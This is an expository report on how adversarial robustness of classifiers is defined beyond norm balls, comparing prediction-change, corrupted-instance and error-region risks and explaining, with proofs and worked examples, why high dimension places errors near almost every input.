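# Definitions of adversarial robustness beyond the norm ball, and what high dimension does to them

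## The norm-ball definition and what can be changed in it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which take an input x, such as a photograph, and return one label, h(x), from a fixed list. The true label is c(x). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising a neural network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify it. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the image. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

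Under the usual definition, a classifier is robust at x if it correctly classifies x and every other input within a fixed distance of x. The distance is nearly always measured with an L-p norm, so the inputs within it form a norm ball. Most alternative definitions modify this one.

### Norms, balls and robust risk

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 coordinates, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. That count is the ambient dimension, d. The p-norm turns the difference v = x' − x between two such lists into a single size:

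$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Three versions dominate the work on attacks, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out. L-2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity, the limit of the formula as p grows, is the largest change to any single coordinate. L-0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the coordinates that changed at all. L-1, the sum of the absolute changes, turns up less often. The norm ball of radius ε around x is

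$$B_p(x,\epsilon) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use what they describe as the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes: L-infinity with radius 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most eight steps. That gives 17 options for each of 3,072 coordinates, or about 10^3780 images in one ball (fewer where values already sit near 0 or 255). The size of a change depends heavily on the norm:

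| Change to the image | L-0 | L-1 | L-2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One coordinate moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Robust risk scores a classifier over the whole data distribution. It is the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one wrongly classified point in its ball:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(h) = \Pr_{x}\big[\,\exists\, x' \in B_p(x,\epsilon) : h(x') \ne c(x)\,\big]$$

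At radius zero, robust risk is the ordinary error rate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, replace the ball in the formula with an arbitrary set, which makes many of the alternative definitions possible. This report calls the set of inputs an attacker may substitute for x the allowed set. The probability is still taken over natural inputs, so robust risk covers only the neighbourhoods of typical data, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

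Robust accuracy is one minus robust risk. Nobody can check 10^3780 images, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running strong attacks and counting the inputs the classifier still gets right. The estimate is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed. A certificate is a proof that no input in a given allowed set changes the classifier's answer, so it also holds against future attacks. Counting the correctly classified inputs that have certificates gives a lower bound. This bound tends to be conservative, because a classifier can be robust at a point where the available proof technique cannot show it.

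One standard network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs that an attack has already altered. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it practical with a one-step attack: compute how the model's loss (its penalty for being wrong) responds to each coordinate, then move every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, training against this attack cut the error rate under it from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then stated the general aim as a nested problem:

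$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the true label, L for the loss and S for the permitted changes. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. For the attack, they took several small steps, returning to the ball whenever a step left it. At larger radii, networks trained only against the one-step attack showed no robustness to the multi-step one. Their own CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack at radius 8/255. A 2023 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined reaches 71.07% under attack, which is a real gain but still far from solving the problem on very small pictures.

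A threat model fully describes an attacker by stating its goal, knowledge and allowed set. A norm ball specifies only the allowed set. The goal may be to cause any mistake or one particular wrong label. The attacker's knowledge may range from complete access to the network, which Carlini and Wagner assume, to seeing only its answers. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that attack success rates are meaningful only under a stated threat model and cannot be compared across threat models.

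### Why the ball, and why only as a proxy

The norm ball is easy to define and search, since a point that leaves it can be returned in one fast operation. It also spares researchers from asking a person to label each altered image, which is slow and expensive. They assume that the true label does not change inside a small enough ball, so they score the classifier on altered images using the label of the original image at the centre.

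Goodfellow and colleagues originally argued for L-infinity on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards all information finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond when every coordinate changes by less than that. A radius of 8/255 is much larger than this argument justifies and relies on the label assumption instead. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) later argued that ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, so that the test covers as much of the input space as possible, and that imperceptibility was never the goal.

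Goodfellow used that aim to compare norms on handwritten digits. The closest pair of images from different classes by L-2 distance was a 4 and a 9, which were 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per coordinate to another 4 moved it 4.8 in L-2, but it was still a 4. An L-2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also include images of other digits. In L-infinity, the noise moved the 4 by 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. The comparison covers one dataset and one kind of noise, and Goodfellow concedes that L-0 and L-1 can do better on other examples.

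Early work with the norm ball did not treat it as a finished definition. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues left better notions of similarity to future research. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives two examples of the mismatch. A slight rotation produces a large L-p distance though a person barely notices it, while a small L-p change can remove a visually important edge. At large radii, the assumption that every point in the ball keeps the original label also fails. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniformly grey. The ball is still the working definition, for instance in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026).

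### Four parts that can change separately

Goodfellow recommends treating robustness as a game in which each side has a list of moves and a cost function. In that game, any definition of robustness specifies what counts as a successful attack, which inputs the attacker may submit, how many of them the classifier must withstand, and which answers the classifier may give.

The success condition in the robust-risk formula follows the corrupted-instance definition, which compares h(x') with c(x), the true label of the original input. The prediction-change definition compares h(x') with h(x), so it needs no true label. The error-region definition compares h(x') with c(x'), the true label of the altered input. All three agree if the classifier is right at x and the true label is constant across the allowed set, but they can differ if either condition fails. Researchers often choose between them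 for convenience. For example, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) uses the original label because the true label of an altered input is unknown.

The allowed set has attracted the most proposals:

- Some replace the norm with another distance. Wasserstein distance measures how much pixel brightness must move and how far. Perceptual distances imitate human judgement; *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares images through the internal activity of a neural network.
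- Others describe changes by a few parameters, such as an angle of rotation, or by a model of how the data vary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes moving from norm-bounded to model-based changes.
- A third group starts from what an attacker can do and what it costs. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) begins from the noise that the measuring electronics add to a signal, and finds that a simple L-infinity ball misses constraints on which signals are feasible.
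- The most radical proposals drop closeness and let the attacker submit anything.

The classifier must usually withstand every allowed change, so a single bad point among 10^3780 counts as failure. A weaker definition requires it to withstand only most changes, so that a randomly drawn one rarely succeeds. Another relaxation still requires it to withstand every change but gives the learner some tolerance in the radius.

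The last part of the definition that can be changed is the set of allowed answers. An ordinary classifier must give a label even to an image of static. A definition can instead let the classifier abstain (decline to give a label) and count abstention on an altered input as a success for the defence.

In principle, each part of the definition can be changed separately, but changing one often creates a reason to change another. If the attacker may submit any input, there is no original x whose label could serve as the standard, so the success condition has to refer to c(x'). Abstention is then hard to leave out, because most possible inputs have no sensible label.

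### Four difficulties of high dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early argument for why high dimension matters. Suppose a model adds up its d input coordinates, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If an attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmd, which grows with d even though the change to each coordinate stays tiny. With 3,072 coordinates and ε = 8/255, the shift is 96.4m. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are equal in size, the typical shift is only 1.74m. The worst case is larger than the typical one by a factor of √d, about 55 here, which is one reason why requiring a model to withstand all perturbations in the ball is much stricter than requiring it to withstand most of them.

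For any definition, it therefore matters whether the guarantee depends on the ambient dimension or on something smaller, such as the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. The concessions made to obtain that guarantee matter just as much. Norm balls face four difficulties in this respect.

In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any set of non-negligible probability. This property is called concentration of measure. The inputs a classifier gets wrong can form such a set, in which case almost every input is close to an error.

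Certificates shrink as dimension grows. The corner of the L-infinity ball in the table lies 1.74 from its centre in L-2 distance. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance is 12.2, so an L-2 certificate needs a radius seven times as large to cover the same per-pixel change. Randomised smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that, for a broad class of noise, the largest L-infinity radius this method can certify falls as 1/√d when the noise level and vote shares stay fixed. They found no such dependence for L-2, although Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe a 1/√d decline in the upper bound there too.

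Learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes that form overlapping Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. A single labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy on this data, but robustness at a fixed L-infinity radius takes on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning algorithm. The increase depends on the data. In a second model, where each coordinate takes one of two values, a simple thresholding step removed it.

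Robustness over one allowed set is little evidence of robustness over another. The one-coordinate change in the table is shorter in L-2 than the full-strength change to every coordinate, yet it lies far outside the L-infinity ball, so a guarantee for that ball does not cover it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, gaining robustness to one type of change must reduce robustness to another. When they trained digit classifiers against L-1, L-2 and L-infinity attacks together, robust accuracy reached only 50%, partly because the training had hidden useful gradients from the attack without removing the errors. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reported mixed results. Training on Gabor patterns, a family of synthetic textures, improved robustness to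 several other kinds of change, including norm-bounded ones, while training on JPEG compression reduced it.

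## Three answers to what counts as a successful attack

The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions differ only in what they compare with h(x'), the classifier's output on the altered input. Researchers have used all three, sometimes under the same name. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted earlier work by the definition it used. They found that the choice of definition could change a classifier's robustness score fivefold on one very simple learning problem.

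### Formulas and users

Let B_r(x) be the set of inputs within distance r of x, under whatever distance applies. The risks under prediction change (PC), corrupted instance (CI) and error region (ER) are

$$R_{PC}(h) = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x) : h(x') \ne h(x)\big]$$

$$R_{CI}(h) = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x) : h(x') \ne c(x)\big]$$

$$R_{ER}(h) = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x) : h(x') \ne c(x')\big]$$

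For each risk, Diochnos and colleagues also define robustness as the average distance from a random input to the nearest x' that counts as a successful attack.

Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition, which is still used for certificates. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), for example, describes an adversary who aims to change the model's prediction, whatever the true label. Mądry and colleagues and Schmidt and colleagues used the corrupted-instance definition, in which the classifier must recover the label of a clean input from a corrupted copy. Gilmer and colleagues used the error-region definition implicitly in a 2018 study of data on high-dimensional spheres, and Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) applied it to a much wider class of spaces in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the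 Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball".

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks never differ by more than the ordinary error rate. If the classifier is right at x, then h(x) = c(x) and the two conditions are identical. If it is wrong at x, the corrupted-instance condition already holds with x' = x. No similar bound relates either risk to the error-region risk, because c(x') can differ from c(x). The table lists the cases for a picture of a 3, and its last column is a hybrid definition.

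| From x (a 3) to x' | PC | CI | ER | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a 3; the answer goes from 3 to 5 | success | success | success | success |
| Now a 5; the answer stays 3 | – | – | success | – |
| Now a 5; the answer goes from 3 to 5 | success | success | – | – |
| Still a 3; the answer was 5 all along | – | success | success | – |
| Still a 3; the answer goes from 5 to 3 | success | – | – | – |

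Suggala, Prasad and colleagues proposed the hybrid definition in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018). They count an attack as successful only if the classifier was right at x, the true label is the same at x', and the classifier is wrong at x'. They were addressing a reported conflict between accuracy and robustness. When two nearby inputs have different true labels, an accurate classifier must change its answer between them, and the usual definition counts that change as a failure. They proved that the hybrid definition removes the conflict if the reference labels are themselves the best possible, because a classifier that minimises any weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk is then as accurate as the data allow. To prove the same result under the usual definition, they also assume that the true label stays constant within the permitted distance of practically every input.

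Later work uses similar conditions. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines adversarial examples in nearly the same way, but adds a label for nonsensical inputs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also excludes changes that alter the true label, but treats an ordinary mistake as an attack of size zero. All of these definitions leave out the case where the 3 becomes a 5 and the classifier still answers 3.

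### Two assumptions and a perfect classifier

The prediction-change definition matches the error-region definition when the model is correct at x and the true label is constant across the allowed set. The corrupted-instance definition also matches it when the true label is constant across that set, even if the model is wrong at x.

The first assumption fails on every input the model already gets wrong, which is about 5% of test images for the standard CIFAR-10 network described earlier. This error rate is easy to measure, and it limits the effect of the failure. The second assumption is harder to check. It fails whenever the radius reaches an input of another class, and for some tasks the smallest possible change is enough. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the label of a string of bits depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, so flipping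 any one of those bits changes the true label. The second assumption also matters for other allowed sets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, for example, restricts its models of natural variation to changes that preserve the label.

The definitions give different results for a perfect classifier, one with h = c everywhere. It has no error region, so under the error-region definition its risk is zero at every radius and its robustness is infinite. Under the other two definitions, its robustness is the average distance to the nearest input of another class, which is finite. For parity that distance is one bit, so even a perfect classifier has a risk of 100% at the smallest possible radius. A poor score under these two definitions may therefore reflect the task rather than the classifier.

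Under the error-region definition, a classifier's adversarial risk can, oddly, be lower than its ordinary error rate, as a referee pointed out in the NIPS reviews of *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018). If identical inputs can carry different labels, even the best possible classifier makes some ordinary errors, but its error-region risk is zero when it is itself the standard of truth.

Under the error-region definition, only a classifier that makes no errors is infinitely robust. Diochnos and colleagues proved that, for uniformly random strings of n bits, changing on the order of √n bits is enough to raise any classifier's error-region risk from 1% to 50%. Changing the definition of a successful attack therefore does not by itself remove the dependence on ambient dimension.

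### A worked example: conjunctions

A monotone conjunction labels a string of n bits true if every bit on some list is 1, and false otherwise. With bits 1, 5 and 8 on the list, for instance, the other bits are irrelevant. Suppose that the true rule c and the learned rule h are both conjunctions, with |c| and |h| bits on their lists. Inputs are uniformly random strings, and distance is the number of flipped bits. Diochnos and colleagues proved that

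$$\text{Rob}_{PC} = \frac{|h|}{2} + 2^{-|h|}, \qquad \frac{|h|}{4} < \text{Rob}_{CI} < |h| + \frac{1}{2},$$

$$\frac{\min(|h|,|c|)}{16} \le \text{Rob}_{ER} \le 1 + \min(|h|,|c|) \quad \text{if } h \ne c.$$

The main term in the prediction-change formula comes from the fact that about half of the |h| listed bits in a random string are 0, and an attacker must flip all of them to turn "false" into "true". The tiny extra term comes from strings that h already labels true, where one flip is enough.

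Now suppose n = 100, h lists all 100 bits and c lists only 20 of them. Under prediction change, the attacker has to flip every 0 to a 1, which takes about 50 flips. Under error region, the attacker only has to flip the zeros among the 20 bits in c, about 10 on average. The true label is then "true", but h still outputs "false" because some of the other 80 bits are 0.

The 50-flip attack can only end at the string of 100 ones, where h and c both output "true". Prediction change therefore counts a correctly classified input as a successful attack, and does not count a real error 40 flips closer.

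Diochnos and colleagues ran FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm that starts with every bit on its list and removes each bit that is 0 in a training example labelled true. They used 100-bit strings and 30 target sizes, with 500 runs per size and 7,232 training examples per run, and measured robustness on 10,000 new inputs per run. When the target had 20 bits or more, at most about one random string in a million was true, so the training set almost never included one and the algorithm returned its initial list of 100 bits. That list still misclassified fewer than one input in 10,000. Its robustness was about 50 bits under prediction change and corrupted instance, whatever the target. Under error region it was about half the target's size, or 10 bits for a target of 20 and 25 bits for a target of 50.

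When the target had eight bits or fewer, FIND-S always recovered it exactly. By the formula above, a perfectly learned eight-bit rule has a prediction-change robustness of about 4 bits, compared with 50 for the rule FIND-S returned when it learned nothing. The error-region definition reverses that ranking and gives the perfect rule infinite robustness.

The size of the gap depends on the learner. A second algorithm in the same study kept its lists to at most eight bits, so for larger targets |h| was the smaller number and the theorems give similar values for all three definitions. Random bit strings are also very different from photographs. The example proves that the definitions can rank classifiers in opposite orders, but it doesn't show how often they do so on real data.

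### When the label changes and the answer does not

An altered input is an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the classifier's prediction has not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* and set no limit on the size of the change. They built an invertible network, which can run backwards from its output to an image. The classification depends on one output value per class, and the rest have no effect on it. They combined the class values from one image with the remaining values from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it probabilities identical to those of the first across all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. A version of the attack produced the same failure in a conventional network.

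Invariance-based examples are easy to find when the size of the change is unlimited. Any digit that a classifier mistakes for an 8 is one relative to every correctly classified 8. Examples inside a norm ball are more informative. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained for norm-ball robustness were more vulnerable to them than undefended classifiers.

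Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each of 100 test images, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, picked the closest match, and moved the test image towards it within the permitted distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 55 of the 100 images in L-0, where the successful attacks changed 26 pixels on average. In L-infinity it succeeded on 21 at radius 0.3 and 37 at radius 0.4. Of the images altered by hand at radius 0.4, 88% succeeded.

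The team then checked how often various classifiers gave the new digit on the successful images. At radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of them and a network adversarially trained at that radius on none. At radius 0.4, the undefended network agreed on 51%, while Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that radius, agreed on 8%. The samples are small, but every robust model, including networks trained at radii below 0.1, agreed with people less often than the undefended network did, and agreement fell as the training radius grew.

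Certificates did not help. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2019 that their digit classifier gives at least 87% of test images their original, correct label under any change up to radius 0.4. On the 100 machine-made images, it matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made images. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the classifier's output h(x') equals the original label c(x), and on many of these images the correct label c(x') is a different digit.

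These results expose a flaw in corrupted-instance training, which includes standard adversarial training. If the ball contains an input of another class, the training loss rewards the classifier for giving that input the label at the centre, which is the wrong answer there. Suppose a fraction q of natural inputs have such a point within radius r. For each of them, the classifier either departs from c(x) somewhere in the ball, which is a corrupted-instance failure, or answers c(x) throughout, which is an error-region failure at the point where the label differs. Hence

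$$R_{CI}(h) + R_{ER}(h) \ge q$$

for every classifier. Once q is large, pushing corrupted-instance risk towards zero forces error-region risk up.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because all the models compared classified 99% of clean digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how uniform the data is. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset contains few of the awkward shapes that their attack produces. Crude features can also predict the label in such data, even after huge changes to the image. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue to an 8. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem, but models trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

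A smaller radius would exclude perturbations that change the label, but it would also exclude larger perturbations that people consider harmless. Replacing the norm with a better distance might help, though Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect distance is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. If inputs of the same class were always closer together under some distance than inputs of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input by its nearest labelled example.

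### How often this matters for photographs

The referee who raised the point about noisy labels also objected that work on adversarial examples usually concerns changes too small to alter the class, and the definitions coincide for such changes. Mahloujifar and colleagues prefer the error-region definition but concede that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification.

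That was a fair description of 2018, when most networks failed long before an image stopped resembling its label. It is less true of stronger networks, because some attacks fool them only by changing what the picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network to 73.71% robust accuracy at the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255, then examined the 2,629 attacked images that it got wrong. Three people and GPT-4 labelled these images, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer fitted their original label. Removing the invalid images from the benchmark raised the network's score to 79.49%.

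Most of the invalid images had become ambiguous, with no clear object. In the other 39%, about 280 images or 2.8% of the test set, the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer. The corrupted-instance definition counts each of these as a failure, but under the error-region definition the network is arguably right. The figures are rough because the images are tiny and all three human judges belonged to the research team. Even so, invalid images accounted for 28% of the network's remaining errors, too many to ignore when comparing the best defences. Average human accuracy on the attacked images was about 90%, close to the level at which the team predicted, by extrapolation, that further training would stop helping.

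### Who supplies the label of x'?

The definitions also differ in how many labels they require. Prediction change requires none, so a defender can check it on unlabeled live inputs. Corrupted instance requires one label per test input, which a benchmark already has. Error region requires the true label of every altered input that the attack tries, and Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 people to label a few hundred such inputs.

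The missing labels are also an obstacle in theory. Gourdeau and colleagues describe data in which the first two bits of every natural input are equal. One possible true rule copies the first bit and another copies the second. Natural examples cannot distinguish the two rules, but the rules give different labels once an attacker flips either bit. Any classifier therefore has an error-region risk of at least one half under one of the two rules when the attacker can flip one bit. Gourdeau and colleagues also proved that, for monotone conjunctions on uniformly random n-bit inputs, a polynomial number of random examples is enough to learn robustly if the attacker flips on the order of log n bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than that. This limit does not apply to a learner that can query the true label of any input it chooses, because it can identify the conjunction exactly.

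That difficulty helps explain why the error-region definition is less common. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes it as much less studied than the constant-in-the-ball definition, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that the field has no universally agreed definition. Diochnos and colleagues suggest separating the definition from the method of measuring it. Error region would then be the standard, and prediction change and corrupted instance would be ways to estimate it when c(x') is unavailable. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the true label stays the same within the chosen radius, which researchers can test by showing people a sample of the attacked inputs.

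## Why high dimension puts errors near almost every input

Even if a classifier gets only 1% of inputs wrong, nearly all of the other 99% can lie close to a misclassified input when the space is high-dimensional. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that this happens to every classifier with a fixed error rate if its inputs come from a concentrated space. The proof is short and doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

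### Expansion and concentration

A metric probability space is a set of inputs with a distance d and a probability distribution μ, where μ(A) is the probability that a random input falls in the set A. The b-expansion of A contains every input within distance b of it:

$$A_b = \{x : d(x, A) \le b\}$$

If E is the error region, E_b is the set of inputs from which an attacker with budget b can reach an error. The error-region risk at radius b is μ(E_b), so a classifier's robustness depends on how quickly μ(E_b) grows as b increases.

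The concentration function measures the slowest such growth for large sets:

$$\alpha(b) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(A_b) : \mu(A) \ge 1/2\}$$

If a set holds at least half the probability and is expanded by b, α(b) is the most probability that can remain outside it. On a line segment of length 1 with uniform probability, the worst set is one half of the segment, so α(b) = 1/2 − b. An attacker there has to cross much of the segment to get from one half to the other. A space is concentrated if α(b) is close to zero even when b is much smaller than the distance between two typical points.

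### The proof

Suppose the classifier's ordinary error rate, ε = μ(E), is greater than α(b₁). Mahloujifar and colleagues show that more than half of all inputs then lie within b₁ of an error, and all but a fraction α(b₂) lie within b₁ + b₂.

1. Suppose the first claim is false, so that μ(E_{b₁}) ≤ 1/2. Let S be the set of inputs outside E_{b₁}. It holds at least half the probability, and each of its points is more than b₁ from any error.
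2. Because S holds at least half the probability, its own expansion satisfies μ(S_{b₁}) ≥ 1 − α(b₁) > 1 − ε.
3. The probabilities of S_{b₁} and E add up to more than 1, so the two sets share some point z.
4. Since z is in S_{b₁}, some point y of S lies within b₁ of it. But z is an error, so y is within b₁ of an error, which contradicts step 1. Hence μ(E_{b₁}) > 1/2.
5. E_{b₁} now holds more than half the probability, so expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂). By the triangle inequality, every point in this larger set is within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

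The proof uses only the probability ε of the error region, so it covers any classifier and would also work for any other set of undesirable inputs. The condition ε > α(b₁) requires the classifier to make some errors, so the result does not apply to a perfect classifier. Steps 2 and 5 use the concentration of the distribution that the inputs come from, so concentration of the uniform distribution over all possible images, for example, implies nothing about photographs. Treating μ(E_b) as the risk assumes that the attacker may move an input to any point within distance b and that one error there counts as a failure.

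In many standard spaces, called normal Lévy families, α(b) is at most k₁exp(−k₂b²n), where n is the dimension, k₁ and k₂ are constants, and distances are scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart. Substituting this into the theorem gives a budget that raises the risk to at least 1 − γ:

$$b_1 + b_2 = \frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\varepsilon)} + \sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2\, n}}$$

Any perturbation budget above a certain threshold is enough to reach an error from almost every input. The threshold shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the input dimension, while a lower error rate raises it only through the square root of a logarithm. Keeping errors at a fixed distance as n grows therefore requires the classifier's error rate to fall exponentially in n.

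### The numbers for strings of bits

The Boolean hypercube is the set of all strings of n bits. Let every string be equally likely, and let distance be the number of flipped bits (Hamming distance). The exact worst case is a Hamming ball, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones, because Hamming balls expand most slowly among all sets of a given size.

Take n = 10,000. A random string has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2 = 50. A ball that holds 1% of the strings contains those with about 4,884 ones or fewer, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the average. From a typical string with 5,000 ones, an attacker reaches that ball by turning about 116 ones into zeros. From an unusual string with 5,116 ones, it takes about 233 flips, and only 1% of strings have more ones than that. Any other error region of the same size is at least as easy to reach. Diochnos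 and colleagues give the general formula for large n. To raise the risk from μ to μ′, an attacker needs at most about

$$r \approx \sqrt{n}\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{2}$$

flips, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has accumulated probability p. Rounded up, this comes to 1.17√n flips to go from 1% to 50% and 2.34√n to go from 1% to 99%. Direct calculations for the three lengths in the table agree with these figures.

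| Bits n | Flips, 1% to 50% | Flips, 1% to 99% | Share of bits, 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 74 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 117 | 234 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 370 | 740 | 0.7% |

Two random strings of 10,000 bits differ in about 5,000 places, so 234 flips is a small change. The attacker's advantage comes from making every flip push in the same direction, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums. The number of ones varies by only about √n among random n-bit strings, so a few multiples of √n such flips cover that whole range.

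Better accuracy helps little. Under the formula, cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, roughly doubles the number of flips needed to reach 50% risk, from 116 to about 238.

### Spaces without norms

The proof needs a distance, but the distance need not come from an L-p norm, and the coordinates need not be numbers. Suppose an input has n independent parts, each with its own distribution. A part could be a word, a colour or an answer on a form. Let distance be the number of parts that differ. An inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand, which Mahloujifar and colleagues use, then bounds the expansion of every set:

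$$\mu(A_b) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(A)}$$

For an error rate of 1%, changing 3.04√n of an input's n parts is enough to raise the risk to 99%. For an input with 10,000 parts, that is 304 parts. The result holds for any kind of part, but it depends on the parts being independent, which the words of a sentence and the pixels of a photograph are not.

Independence is sufficient for concentration but not necessary. Mahloujifar and colleagues' examples of concentration include the set of all orderings of n items, where distance is the number of positions that differ, and the sphere, solid ball, cube and Gaussian distribution under ordinary distance. They also include the group of rotations in n dimensions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the rotation group to show that image-processing networks with random weights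 have adversarial examples.

The theorem also covers attacks on training, because a training set of m independent examples is a point in a space with m coordinates, one for each example. If a deterministic learning algorithm has a 1% chance of producing a bad classifier, an attacker can raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most 3.04√m examples with correctly labelled ones. For 50,000 examples, that is about 680 replacements.

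### A network with no measured errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested how real networks behave in a concentrated space by training them to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point was on. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more. They then searched for errors by moving a point around its own sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

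Moving a point around the sphere cannot change its true label, so these attacks succeed under the prediction-change, corrupted-instance, error-region and hybrid definitions alike.

On the sphere, the error region that is hardest to reach is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In 500 dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so a cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins at a height of 0.104, close to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier with error rate μ(E) in n dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n. In 500 dimensions, this expression is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. They trained 60 networks with three architectures, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances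 were close to the theoretical maximum. On this data, the networks could therefore become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

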